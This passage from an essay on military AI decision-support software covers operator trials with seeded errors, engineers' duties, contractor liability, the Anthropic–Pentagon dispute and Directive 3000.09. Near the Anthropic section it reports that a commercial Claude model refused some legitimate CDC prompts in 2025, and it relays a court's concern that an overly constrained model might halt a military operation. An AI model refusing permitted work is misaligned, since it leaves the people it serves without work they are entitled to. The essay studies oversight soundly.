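In the analysis phase, designers and military experts write scenarios, including some in which things go wrong. They ask who makes each moral decision, with what information and under how much time pressure. In the design phase, they choose "team design patterns", standard ways of dividing tasks between people and machines. In one pattern, a drone searches an area while an operator watches and takes over if civilians appear. In another, the operator sets a rule before take-off that forbids low flights over civilians, and the drone follows it. Deciding beforehand gives her more time to think,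 but she knows less about the situation, so some patterns combine both approaches.

The evaluation has three measures:

- **Experienced control:** whether people feel in control, according to questionnaires and interviews.
- **Moral ability:** whether the person deciding had enough expertise, time and situation awareness to decide well and to understand the moral consequences.
- **Values evaluation:** whether the team's behaviour matched its members' values, for instance by asking them afterwards whether their decisions were ethically appropriate.

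The last question is useful only if the people answering it know what happened. Officers who had approved an attack on a school because of an outdated record would probably call their decision appropriate until they learned that the target was a school.

The team tried out parts of this approach with eight soldiers, who walked through a simulated rescue mission on a treadmill in virtual reality. Unarmed, dog-shaped robots helped them search for victims after an explosion in a block of flats. The soldiers said they felt less in control when they didn't know what an out-of-sight robot was doing. Some also didn't want control to mean approving everything a robot did. In response, the designers added requirements that the system show where each robot is and what it is doing, and limit how much the robots and soldiers have to communicate. At a workshop a week later, soldiers pointed out that a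 robot with its camera 70 centimetres above the ground would miss victims whom a standing person would see.

The trial was a good way to find requirements that engineers might have missed. But it was meant to collect early impressions, so it doesn't show whether soldiers with such robots would make better decisions.

The TNO definition of control also causes a problem for decision support. It requires people to make all moral decisions, which rules out any autonomous machine behaviour that influences the outcome. Read strictly, this would forbid software that filters reports, because filtering can affect whether a reviewer ever learns about the family upstairs. Yet van Diggelen and colleagues allow software to help people with moral tasks. A more workable test is whether an operator influenced by the software can still notice when the software is wrong.

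### One requirement from start to finish

Suppose an army starts from the value of civilian protection. One norm that serves this value is that no one approves a target based on outdated information. The army also needs other norms, because recent information can still be wrong.

An engineer might first write, "The system shall display the age of the data." A manufacturer could meet this by putting the date of the last edit in small grey type on a second page. A better version has three parts:

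1. Next to the label of every proposed target, the approval screen shows when somebody last checked what the building is for, or "never checked".
2. If this date is older than the limit for that kind of building, the operator can't approve the target until she attaches a newer observation or records a reason that addresses the age of the information.
3. The system stores her reason, her name, the time and a copy of what her screen showed.

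The second part needs a number. Say that the army will accept at most a 5% chance that a building's use has changed since the last check. At the rate of 2% a month assumed earlier for a town that people are fleeing, the limit is about two and a half months:

0.98^2.5 ≈ 0.95

In a quiet area where only 0.2% change each month, the limit is more than two years. The calculation is easy, but choosing the 5% is a moral decision about how much risk to impose on people who may have moved in. Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, in *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, warn against leaving such choices to developers who are already building the system. The log should name the officer who chose the figure.

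Heijnen and colleagues also distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether it behaves as intended. An inspector could verify the three parts in an afternoon by trying to approve some old records. But the screen could meet all three and still not change what operators do. EDPS (2025), the data protection supervisor for EU institutions, calls human oversight effective if it has a tangible positive effect on outcomes. The army therefore adds a fourth part:

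4. In a realistic trial, operators override at least 90% of the recommendations that rest on outdated facts, and at most 10% of the sound ones.

This combines the two approaches that Langer and colleagues compare, checklists and trials. Checklists are cheap, but an item such as "the operator has been made aware of automation bias" can be true of someone who never catches an error. Trials show whether oversight works, but they need money and people who know how to run experiments, and the results may not apply elsewhere. It is also unclear how often testers should repeat them, and whether a software update or a change of staff requires a new trial.

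### A trial with 40 seeded errors

In a hypothetical trial, officers whose job is to review targets examine 200 files under their usual time limits. The software recommends an attack in every file. The recommendation is sound in 160 of them, but in the other 40 it relies on outdated information that the testers planted, such as a record of a depot that has since become a school. Because the testers know where these seeded errors are, they can measure how often the officers notice them.

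Each of these files must contain some evidence of the error, or nobody could be expected to catch it. The testers also have to keep the files out of the live system, where a missed error could lead to a real attack.

| | Operator overrides | Operator approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is wrong | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| Recommendation is right | 8 | 152 | 160 |

The operators overrode 22 of the 40 wrong recommendations (55%) and 8 of the 160 right ones (5%). The system passes on the second figure but fails badly on the first.

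Both figures matter, because an operator who rejected every file would catch all 40 errors. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, suggest analysing oversight with signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception. It separately measures how well people can tell wrong recommendations from right ones and how readily they override recommendations.

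The theory assumes that each file arouses some suspicion in the operator. Wrong recommendations arouse more suspicion on average than right ones, but the amount varies, so the levels of suspicion for the two groups form overlapping bell curves. The operator overrides a recommendation whenever her suspicion passes a threshold.

Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. To calculate it, one converts each rate into a z-score, the point on a standard bell curve below which that share of the area lies. The z-score is 0.126 for 55% and −1.645 for 5%.

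d′ = 0.126 − (−1.645) ≈ 1.77

A d′ of zero would mean operators can't tell wrong recommendations from right ones at all. At 1.77 they can tell them apart fairly well, but the curves still overlap a good deal.

The criterion, c, shows where the threshold lies in relation to the midpoint between the curves:

c = −(0.126 − 1.645) / 2 ≈ 0.76

A positive criterion means that operators override only when they are strongly suspicious, so they lean towards approval. With the same sensitivity and a criterion of zero, they would override about 81% of the wrong recommendations and 19% of the right ones. They would catch 32 errors instead of 22, but they would also reject about 30 lawful targets instead of 8.

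Low sensitivity and a high criterion need different remedies. Operators with low sensitivity need better evidence or more time to look at it. If their criterion is high, the army could instead tell them to refuse when in doubt, and stop judging them by how many targets they approve. Here even a neutral criterion would leave the system short of 90%, so the operators also need better evidence.

Sensitivity alone would be a poor pass mark. In the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, showing students more of the software's reasoning raised their sensitivity (d′) from about 1.7 to 1.9 by this calculation, but only because they accepted more good advice. A manufacturer could therefore report higher sensitivity even if operators caught no more errors, so the requirement should also set a minimum share of wrong recommendations that operators must reject.

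The 55% is also uncertain because the trial included only 40 errors, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 69%. The average may also hide large differences between officers, as some might catch nearly every error and others almost none. The trial can't show that the new screen helped unless a similar group reviews the same files on the old one.

Finally, one recommendation in five was wrong, probably far more than in real use, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. If only 2% were wrong, the testers would need 2,000 files to include 40 errors. Ten officers could review them in a week if each reviewed 40 files a day.

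### What a perfect score supports

Suppose that the manufacturer improves the screen, and in the next trial operators catch all 60 of 60 seeded errors. The observed miss rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. If operators really missed 5% of such errors, the chance of their catching all 60 would be:

0.95^60 ≈ 0.046

Operators would be unlikely to get a perfect score if their true miss rate were 5%, so the trial supports the claim, at the usual 95% level of confidence, that the rate is below about 5%. It doesn't show that the rate is much lower, because operators with a true miss rate of 3% would still get a perfect score about 16% of the time.

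Dividing three by the number of errors gives an approximation of 3/60, or 5%. To support a claimed miss rate below 1%, operators would have to catch about 300 errors without missing any.

The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent and resemble those that operators will meet in war. Testing reviewers on sixty depots that have become schools shows little about whether they would notice a chatbot's false claim about a ship's cargo. The problem is worse for AI agents, which carry out many-step tasks without detailed instructions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list all of an agent's possible actions and failures in advance, so people also have to supervise agents while they work.

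### Did the operator know?

The trial with 40 seeded errors doesn't show why operators approved 18 wrong recommendations. They may not have known that the facts were outdated, or they may have known and approved the attack anyway.

Human-factors researchers often test what people know by freezing a simulation. In the best-known test, Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, the tester stops the simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the screens and asks participants questions such as where the nearest aircraft is, what it is doing and where it will be in a minute. The tester then compares their answers with the simulator's record. This is better than asking people how aware they feel, but it interrupts their work and partly tests their memory. Other researchers leave the screen on and measure how long people take to answer.

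The same method could test moral perception if the questions concerned the facts that bear on whether an attack is permissible. The tester would stop the trial just after the operator has decided on a file, and ask:

- Who is in or near the building now?
- When did somebody last check what the building is for?
- What in the file counts against attacking it?
- What don't you know that could change your decision?

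The test has to allow "nobody knows" as an answer, and it will often be the right one. If nobody has looked at the upper floor, an operator who says it is empty is wrong to claim to know this, even if it is. Testers should mix in other questions so that operators don't learn to look only for old dates.

Combined with the overrides, the answers might look like this for the 40 wrong recommendations:

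| | Operator overrides | Operator approves |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that the facts were outdated | 19 | 6 |
| Did not know | 3 | 12 |

In 12 cases, a clearer display or more time might have helped. In six, the operators knew the fact and approved the target anyway, so the army should look for pressure from above or a rule that discouraged refusal. The three overrides by operators who didn't know the fact may have been lucky guesses.

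Operators may also see an error and then defer to the machine. To detect this, testers can ask for a first answer before they show the recommendation. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) did this with online reviews and measured, among other things, how often people who were right at first kept their answer when the AI gave wrong advice. If officers first judged 30 of the 40 files correctly and kept their judgement in 22 of those, the rate would be 73%, and they would have abandoned eight correct refusals after seeing the machine's recommendation.

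### Scoring well without weighing anything

If all the seeded errors were old and all the sound recommendations were recent, an operator could get a perfect score by rejecting every record older than a year. Testers can prevent this by including old records that are still correct and new ones that are wrong. But the operator might find a more complicated rule that works on those records too, and apply it without considering whether an attack was justified.

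For the people in the building, a reliable rule is as good as a thoughtful officer, as long as it covers their case. The difference matters when the rule doesn't cover the situation, or when the officer has to explain why she approved an attack. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare tracking to a thermometer, in which the mercury follows the temperature of the room. A thermometer responds reliably without judging anything, so a test of responses can't establish that someone has made a judgement.

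Proportionality is even harder to test, because there is often no agreed right answer. Two careful lawyers may disagree about whether three expected civilian deaths are excessive for destroying a particular depot, so testers can't plant an "error". But they can measure whether software changes people's judgements. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), participants respond to 18 moral dilemmas, some of them after seeing answers from an AI, while a control group responds without any influence. A similar experiment on targeting might find that officers approve 30% of borderline attacks on their own and 60% with the software. This would show that the software strongly influences officers, but not which group was right.

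Asking operators for their reasons is a limited test of moral judgement, because an examiner who grades written reasons might reward good writing instead. Heijnen and colleagues note that people find it hard to put their values into words, because their first sense of right and wrong is often emotional and implicit. Someone who judges well may therefore explain the decision poorly. Operators can also give a good reason for a choice they didn't reach through their own judgement. The cadets whose choices changed on a robot's advice, for example, could still cite the duty to protect people.

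Testers can at least check whether a judgement, once made, has any effect. In some trials, a colleague could play a superior who presses the operator to approve a target she has rejected. If the software lets the superior change her entry to "approved" under her name, the software should fail the trial, however many seeded errors she caught.

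## What do engineers and their employers owe?

A good trial protects people only if someone has a duty to run it and act on the result. In 2015, De Greef and Leveringhaus assigned much of that duty to engineers. The argument is that engineers can foresee the harm, know their product better than its users do, and determine what those users can know.

### Where the duty comes from

Foreseeable harm alone is a weak ground for an obligation. A steelmaker can foresee that some of its steel will end up in bombs, but nobody expects it to check the targets. Engineers who write targeting software can foresee much more specific problems, such as a reviewer with one minute per file relying on whatever label is at the top.

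Developers also have knowledge that their customers lack. Royakkers and Olsthoorn (2018), in *Lethal Military Robots*, argue that developers best understand a new technology and its possible effects, and are best placed to prevent damage. An army can test a classifier, but its developers may be the only ones who know that they trained it on very few pictures of village schools.

The third ground, power over what others can know, matters most for software that displays information. Cummings's example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine for cancer patients. Between 1985 and 1987, a technician could enter wrong data, correct it so that the screen looked right, and then give a lethal dose without knowing it. The only sign of trouble was the message "Malfunction 54". A more careful technician would have seen the same screen. Cummings concludes that designers of decision-support systems have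 ethical responsibilities beyond those of designers who deal only with the physical world. She considers choosing the level of automation a moral decision, because the most efficient level may not be the most ethical one.

### The duty to be able to do one's duty

Jeroen van den Hoven, who co-wrote the tracking and tracing conditions, argued in the 1990s that people who have a responsibility also have a responsibility to make sure they can meet it. He calls this second one a meta-task responsibility. A surgeon has to operate well, so she also has to sleep beforehand. If she operates after 30 hours awake when a colleague could have taken over, tiredness is a poor excuse for a mistake. She owes it to her patients to be rested, but also to herself, since otherwise she may do something she would never have chosen to do.

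Software can make this second responsibility very hard to meet. Suppose a system that is usually right recommends an attack, and the reviewer can neither see its reasons nor consult another source. She has no good argument for refusing, and refusing could get soldiers killed, so following the advice becomes the only choice she can defend. Van den Hoven therefore looks at the earlier decision to put somebody in that position. A junior officer rarely makes that decision, so most of the duty falls on the people who build, buy and configure the system.

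A user's duty doesn't always create a duty for the manufacturer, but it does when she depends on the manufacturer for the facts she needs to fulfil it. A carmaker has no duty to keep a driver sober, even though she has a duty to stay sober. It does owe her a correct speedometer reading, because she has a duty to obey the speed limit and relies on an instrument she can't easily check. Operators depend on targeting software for many more facts. Its makers don't have to make operators conscientious, but they must not leave a conscientious operator unable to find out what she is attacking.

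Van den Hoven and Cummings both later sat on GC REAIM, a commission on military AI that the Dutch government set up. Its report *Responsible by Design* (2025) calls for developers to build in ethical and legal compliance from the earliest stages. Starting early has a practical advantage, because if nobody records when an analyst last checked a building, no later version of the screen can show the date.

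### Seven duties and three codes

These arguments imply that a company that makes targeting software has at least seven duties. The table compares them with the codes of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the engineering association IEEE, and the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE).

| Duty | What it could mean for targeting software | What the codes require |
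|---|---|---|
| Study the users | Watch reviewers work under real time limits | No specific rule, though the ACM wants users and others affected to be a central concern |
| Disclose limits | Tell operators, as well as buyers, what the software does not check | The ACM requires full disclosure of limitations to the appropriate parties |
| Design for foreseeable misuse | Assume that hurried staff will treat a missing warning as clearance | The ACM says it may be best not to build a system if misuse or harm is predictable |
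| Resist misleading claims | Stop the sales team from writing "90% accurate" without saying what that measures | All three require honesty |
| Keep records | Store what the operator saw and who set each threshold | No specific rule |
| Monitor after delivery | Look for wrong approvals and fix their causes | The ACM asks for frequent reassessment when risks are hard to predict |
| Refuse or report | Object when a manager removes a safeguard, and go higher if he ignores the objection | The NSPE requires engineers whose judgement is overruled, where life is in danger, to notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority |

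The codes are strongest on honesty and danger. They give little guidance on studying how operators take in information or recording what they saw, though both duties are central to design for responsibility. The IEEE and the NSPE both put the safety of "the public" first, without specifying whether that includes people in a foreign town under attack. The ACM code is clearer about whom it protects, since it treats all people as stakeholders in computing.

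A bigger weakness is enforcement. The codes apply to individuals, not companies, and an association can do little more than expel a member. Many programmers belong to none of the three. An engineer on a classified project may also risk prosecution if she takes her concerns to a newspaper. Her employer therefore owes her access to someone who is cleared to hear the complaint, doesn't answer to the sales department and can stop a release.

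### Many hands, customers and commanders

Engineers and companies have several reasons for thinking that somebody else is responsible. One is what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands, the difficulty of finding out who is responsible when very many people contributed to a result. Royakkers and Olsthoorn accept that each person's share can be very hard to determine. But a duty can still be clear in advance. If 60 engineers build a system and one of them is in charge of showing the age of the data, she is responsible if the date is missing, whatever the other 59 did.

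Merel Noorman and Deborah Johnson, whom Royakkers and Olsthoorn quote, call a robot for which nobody can be held responsible a poorly designed system. This is a useful standard, but assigning individual tasks isn't enough. One agency may isolate a database to protect secrets, another may merge records to save time, and a vendor may leave data quality to its customer. Each decision can be reasonable on its own, but together they can hide a school from the operator. Somebody has to be responsible for examining their combined effect, and if nobody is, the organisations that failed to appoint someone are at fault.

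A company may also reply that the customer set the requirements. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that designers who have made a limitation clear are no longer responsible if the buyer uses the system anyway. Royakkers and Olsthoorn counter with the view that a robot that can't reliably tell civilians from soldiers is an unacceptable risk even if its makers admit the problem. Disclosure shifts some responsibility, but only to people who receive the warning and can act on it. Warning a procurement office doesn't help a reviewer who arrives three years later. And if a limitation is so serious that no operator could work around it, the company shouldn't sell the system for that purpose.

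The third reply is that commanders decide. Armin Krishnan, also quoted by Royakkers and Olsthoorn, proposes that the manufacturer is at fault if a robot operates outside its specified parameters, and the commander if she uses it where its use is illegal. Under Krishnan's rule, neither is at fault in the case that matters most here, where software works exactly as specified but its display gives the commander an honest but false belief.

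Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a senior officer could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Someone would then always be accountable, and officers might be more cautious about using such weapons. But the officer wouldn't know any more about the weapon after accepting the blame, and the manufacturer would have one less reason to fix it.

### The moral crumple zone

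People in that position can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls "moral crumple zones". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure over which she had little control, and this protects the technology's reputation.

Elish uses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as an example. Much of the early blame fell on the operators, although, as Cummings notes, the instrument panels overwhelmed them with confusing and misleading information. A valve was stuck open, but one light made them think it had closed, because the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

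The same interface can be both a moral buffer, which makes an operator feel less responsible, and a crumple zone, which makes other people hold her more responsible. For example, a reviewer who approves a recommendation may feel that the software made the decision, while the log contains only her name. Human review is especially easy to misuse in this way. If a company adds an "approve" button but gives the reviewer only 20 seconds and no evidence, the main effect is that she can be blamed for the decision.

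Operators can deserve blame. According to Royakkers and Olsthoorn, Leveringhaus argued in 2016 that an operator must still take adequate steps to get the morally relevant facts, and can be negligent for relying on technology that endangers innocent people. A fair investigation would ask whether the operator could have learned the relevant fact and acted on it with the time and tools she had. A reviewer could have done so if her screen showed a note about children and she ignored it, but not if the screen didn't show the note and she had no way to find it. Investigators can tell which happened only if the system stored what she saw.

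### When the contract leaves out the data

Some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir's disclaimer about the data behind the system raises the question of how far a contract can settle what engineers and their employers owe.

Leaving data quality out of a contract can be reasonable, because the government collects the intelligence and controls the databases, and a vendor may not have permission to see the records. But a contract divides liability between the parties who sign it. The reviewers who use the software normally haven't read the contract, and the people in the targeted building never agreed to it.

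The vendor's remaining duty depends on what it knows, or could easily find out, about its users' beliefs. Suppose a quiz shows that 12 of 20 reviewers wrongly believe the software checks how old intelligence is. The vendor could build the check, correct the training or put a notice on the approval screen, which might take a day. Doing nothing would be morally negligent, even if the contract allowed it, because the vendor would be leaving people in danger to save itself so little work.

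A vendor isn't excused because it never asked users what they think its software does, since people predictably overestimate what software does for them. If the army refuses to let the vendor talk to users, the vendor has a more limited duty to explain the risk in writing to the officials who run the programme and ask them to pass the warning on. The public evidence doesn't show what Palantir knew about its users' expectations before the strike, so we can't tell from it whether the company failed in this duty.

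### Can a court hold a developer liable?

Royakkers and Olsthoorn explain that in most Western countries a manufacturer is liable mainly for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. But they report that designers of military equipment are rarely held accountable for accidents that result from poor design.

American law gives these companies considerable protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine helicopter pilot who had drowned after a crash argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if three conditions hold:

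1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment met them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The third condition gives a vendor a reason to disclose the dangers it knows about, but not to look for others. The first gives it a reason to want precise requirements, because it may be unable to use this defence if the army asked only for software that "preserves judgement".

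Foreign civilians face a further obstacle. Relatives of people who died on Iran Air 655 sued the United States and companies that had helped to build Aegis, but a federal appeals court dismissed the case in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). The court reasoned that in wartime nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people targeted by authorised military force, even if the attack was a mistake, and applied the same reasoning to the manufacturers. A family from Minab who sued a software company in the same court would have to overcome that precedent.

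Criminal law applies to suppliers who know what they are contributing to. In 1946 a British military court sentenced to death two men who had supplied the poison gas Zyklon B to the SS knowing that it was used to kill people. An engineer who carelessly leaves a date off a screen does not know what the omission will contribute to.

The law is therefore weakest against the most likely wrong, a careless design that misleads an honest operator. Royakkers and Olsthoorn warn that if nobody is legally responsible for malfunctions, there is hardly any incentive to learn from them. They want regulators to define reasonable care for armed robots, including a proper hazard assessment before large-scale deployment and features such as an emergency stop. In 2007 a malfunctioning robotic gun in South Africa killed nine soldiers. An emergency stop might help when a gun keeps firing, but an operator misled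 by software would have no reason to use it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Refusing to remove a safeguard can be expensive, as Anthropic found in 2026. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its language model, Claude, since 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

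Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's ban on fully autonomous weapons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that today's leading AI systems are not reliable enough for such weapons, and that the company would not knowingly supply a product that endangered soldiers and civilians. This argument appeals to the developer's special knowledge, but the statement gives no error rates that would let outsiders check the claim. His case against surveillance rested instead on democratic values and gaps in the law.

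On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology more than an hour before the deadline, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

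In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the prospect that an overly constrained model could shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

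Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The majority's worry has some basis. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. An unexpected refusal during a rescue could lead to deaths. But the two disputed bans were terms in a usage policy. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. Restrictions trained into a model are a separate matter, and a supplier should declare them in advance and let the customer test them. If the customer finds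 them unacceptable, it can buy from someone else, as Lin said the Pentagon was free to do.

Critics of Anthropic object to vendor limits both in principle and because of the practical risk. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of technology a mission depends on. Acting attorney general Todd Blanche said that operational control belongs to the president and the department (quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). Anthropic agrees that operational decisions are the military's to make and says its two exceptions concern only broad areas of use.

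The Pentagon's best argument is that the law already forbids attacks without feasible precautions, so "all lawful uses" would not permit a reckless autonomous weapon. But a commander can apply that law properly only if she knows how the model fails, so the supplier must at least disclose this. Elected governments should decide how their armed forces fight, but a company need not supply a product for a use in which it expects the product to kill the wrong people. If it refuses openly, before an operation depends on its product, the government remains free to choose another supplier, which it would not be if the company secretly weakened its model.

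On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

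Even if Anthropic won completely, operators who use decision-support software would gain little, because the company's ban covers weapons that select and attack targets without a person. An analyst could ask Claude to summarise the file on a suspected arms store, and a commander could approve a strike on it after reading only the summary, without breaking either of Anthropic's two rules.

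## What do laws, directives and military standards require of the design?

The Pentagon's rules might not cover that analyst's summary either. Its main policy on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

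The directive's requirement is close to design for responsibility, but it doesn't define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the US government said that the appropriate level of human judgement varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgement doesn't require manual control of the weapon. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a ship under missile attack has seconds to decide while a headquarters planning next week's strikes has days. But without a definition, a manufacturer can argue that almost any level was appropriate.

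### What the screen has to show

The directive has three requirements for the interface, which are meant to let operators make informed decisions about targets:

1. Trained operators can readily understand it, for example because it shows which actions are theirs and which are the system's.
2. It gives transparent feedback on the system's status.
3. It has clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

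All three concern the machine. A screen could meet them without showing that a family lives above the workshop.

Another clause comes closer to addressing moral perception by requiring data sources that relevant personnel can see, audit and explain. An officer could cite it to demand that every label show its date and source. But a manufacturer could reply that the "relevant personnel" are the engineers who maintain the database, not the person who approves the strike.

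The directive also aims to minimise "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. It's unclear whether this includes the strike on the school at Minab. Commanders presumably didn't intend to attack a school, but they did intend to hit that building, and the missile hit it. An engineer who reads the term narrowly will work on keeping missiles on course and ignore how their targets are labelled.

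The directive's rules on testing are stronger. Before the armed forces field certain autonomous weapons, three senior officials must verify that the interface, training and procedures have been shown to allow people to exercise judgement. The directive sets no measure or pass mark for this, but other officials must formulate "concrete, testable requirements", which could include a trial with seeded errors.

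### Is targeting software a weapon system?

The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes systems that use autonomy to identify potential targets, cue them to operators and prioritise selected ones, as long as an operator still chooses what to attack, and Maven does much of this.

Whether the directive covers Maven therefore depends on the meaning of "weapon system", for which the directive refers to the Pentagon's dictionary. The dictionary defines the term as a weapon together with the related equipment, services and personnel it needs to be self-sufficient. Read broadly, this definition makes software that supplies targets for missiles part of the system that fires them, but on a narrow reading the software is an intelligence tool that serves many weapons.

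*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right, and that the definitions should be updated to say so. This broad reading fits the directive's purpose better, because at Minab the decision to attack depended on a database record, not on how the missile steered. But the directive's current text doesn't settle the question.

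If the directive covered the software, the armed forces would have to test it realistically, review its legality and train operators to understand its limits. That training might have corrected the belief that Maven checked the age of intelligence. The armed forces would not have to submit the software to the three senior officials, because the directive exempts purely semi-autonomous systems from that review.

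The directive also defines an operator as someone who operates a platform or weapon system. An analyst who asks a chatbot about a ship's cargo is not an operator under this definition, even if aircraft take off because of the answer.

### The 2026 revision and the Pentagon's AI strategy

In June 2026 President Trump ordered changes to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and required yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version, so the clauses above may have changed.

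The memorandum requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. That ability could help an operator stop a malfunctioning drone, but the definition doesn't require anyone to know who is in a building before the first strike. The only mention of human oversight is a complaint that America's competitors neglect it. A revised directive could keep or weaken the clause on human judgement and arguably still be consistent with the memorandum.

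In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked what would protect people if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement.

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 gives some grounds for the concern. Shephard Media's *US pledges to become "AI-first warfighting force"* describes a plan to use AI in fighting, intelligence and office work, with competitions to find and expand new ways of fighting. The strategy also set up a board that can waive non-statutory requirements, and Directive 3000.09 is a policy, not a statute.

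The strategy and the directive don't strictly conflict, because software can reach operators quickly and still show them the date of every record. But a trial with 2,000 files takes time, and an official whose superiors judge her by speed has a reason to shorten it. The directive already allows the deputy secretary to waive the senior reviews for urgent military need.

Some members of Congress want stronger rules. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) would write oversight of autonomous weapons and military AI into law, while making it policy to maximise the use of both as far as practicable. A Senate committee has approved draft rules of this kind, and a House committee has approved a less detailed version that defers more to the Pentagon. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, it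 is uncertain whether the full Congress will pass the Senate rules.

The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the existing directive or which weapons it has reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how well the directive works, or whether the Pentagon has rejected any designs for giving operators too little information.

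### Legal review before use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each member state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined the Protocol, but its own policy requires similar reviews. Directive 3000.09 extends these reviews to modifications of the systems it covers.

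The reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use. A weapon fails if nobody can direct it at a specific military target. A rifle passes because a soldier can aim it at a combatant, even though he can also shoot a civilian with it.

Lawyers disagree about whether decision-support systems need legal review. Opponents argue that software which only gives advice doesn't injure anyone, and that armies don't ask lawyers to review every map and radio. Supporters point to the words "means or method", which are broader than "weapon". An army that used to investigate each target and now approves hundreds of software-nominated targets a day has arguably adopted a new method of warfare.

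The second argument is stronger for software that nominates or ranks targets, because its output affects whether an attack is lawful at least as much as the choice of missile does. The argument is weaker for a general chatbot, although one that an army uses to prepare target files has much the same role.

If a review does cover such software, the interface is part of the evidence. Suppose testers find that ordinary staff under ordinary deadlines regularly approve attacks on homes because the screen hides the age of the data. Those approvals are part of the software's expected use, even if the manual tells staff to verify every target. The lawyer reviewing it therefore needs the test results as well as the manual.

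A review also assesses a system only as it is on one date. The lawyer might approve software that uses an accurate database, but three years later the same software could be dangerous because nobody has updated the records. Engineers would consider the software unmodified, so nothing would prompt a new review. The armed forces could solve this by setting a maximum age for the data as a condition of approval.

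Military lawyers are also under pressure to review weapons quickly. In October 2026 the Pentagon told its lawyers to finish reviews of counter-drone weapons generally within ten days of receiving the necessary information. The same policy requires officials who refuse a request to use such a weapon to record their reasons and send them to a task force, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which reprinted the announcement. Ten days may be enough to review another version of a familiar jammer, but if the Pentagon extended the policy to targeting, it would be very little time to review software whose effects depend on how hundreds of people use it.

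### British policy and engineering standards

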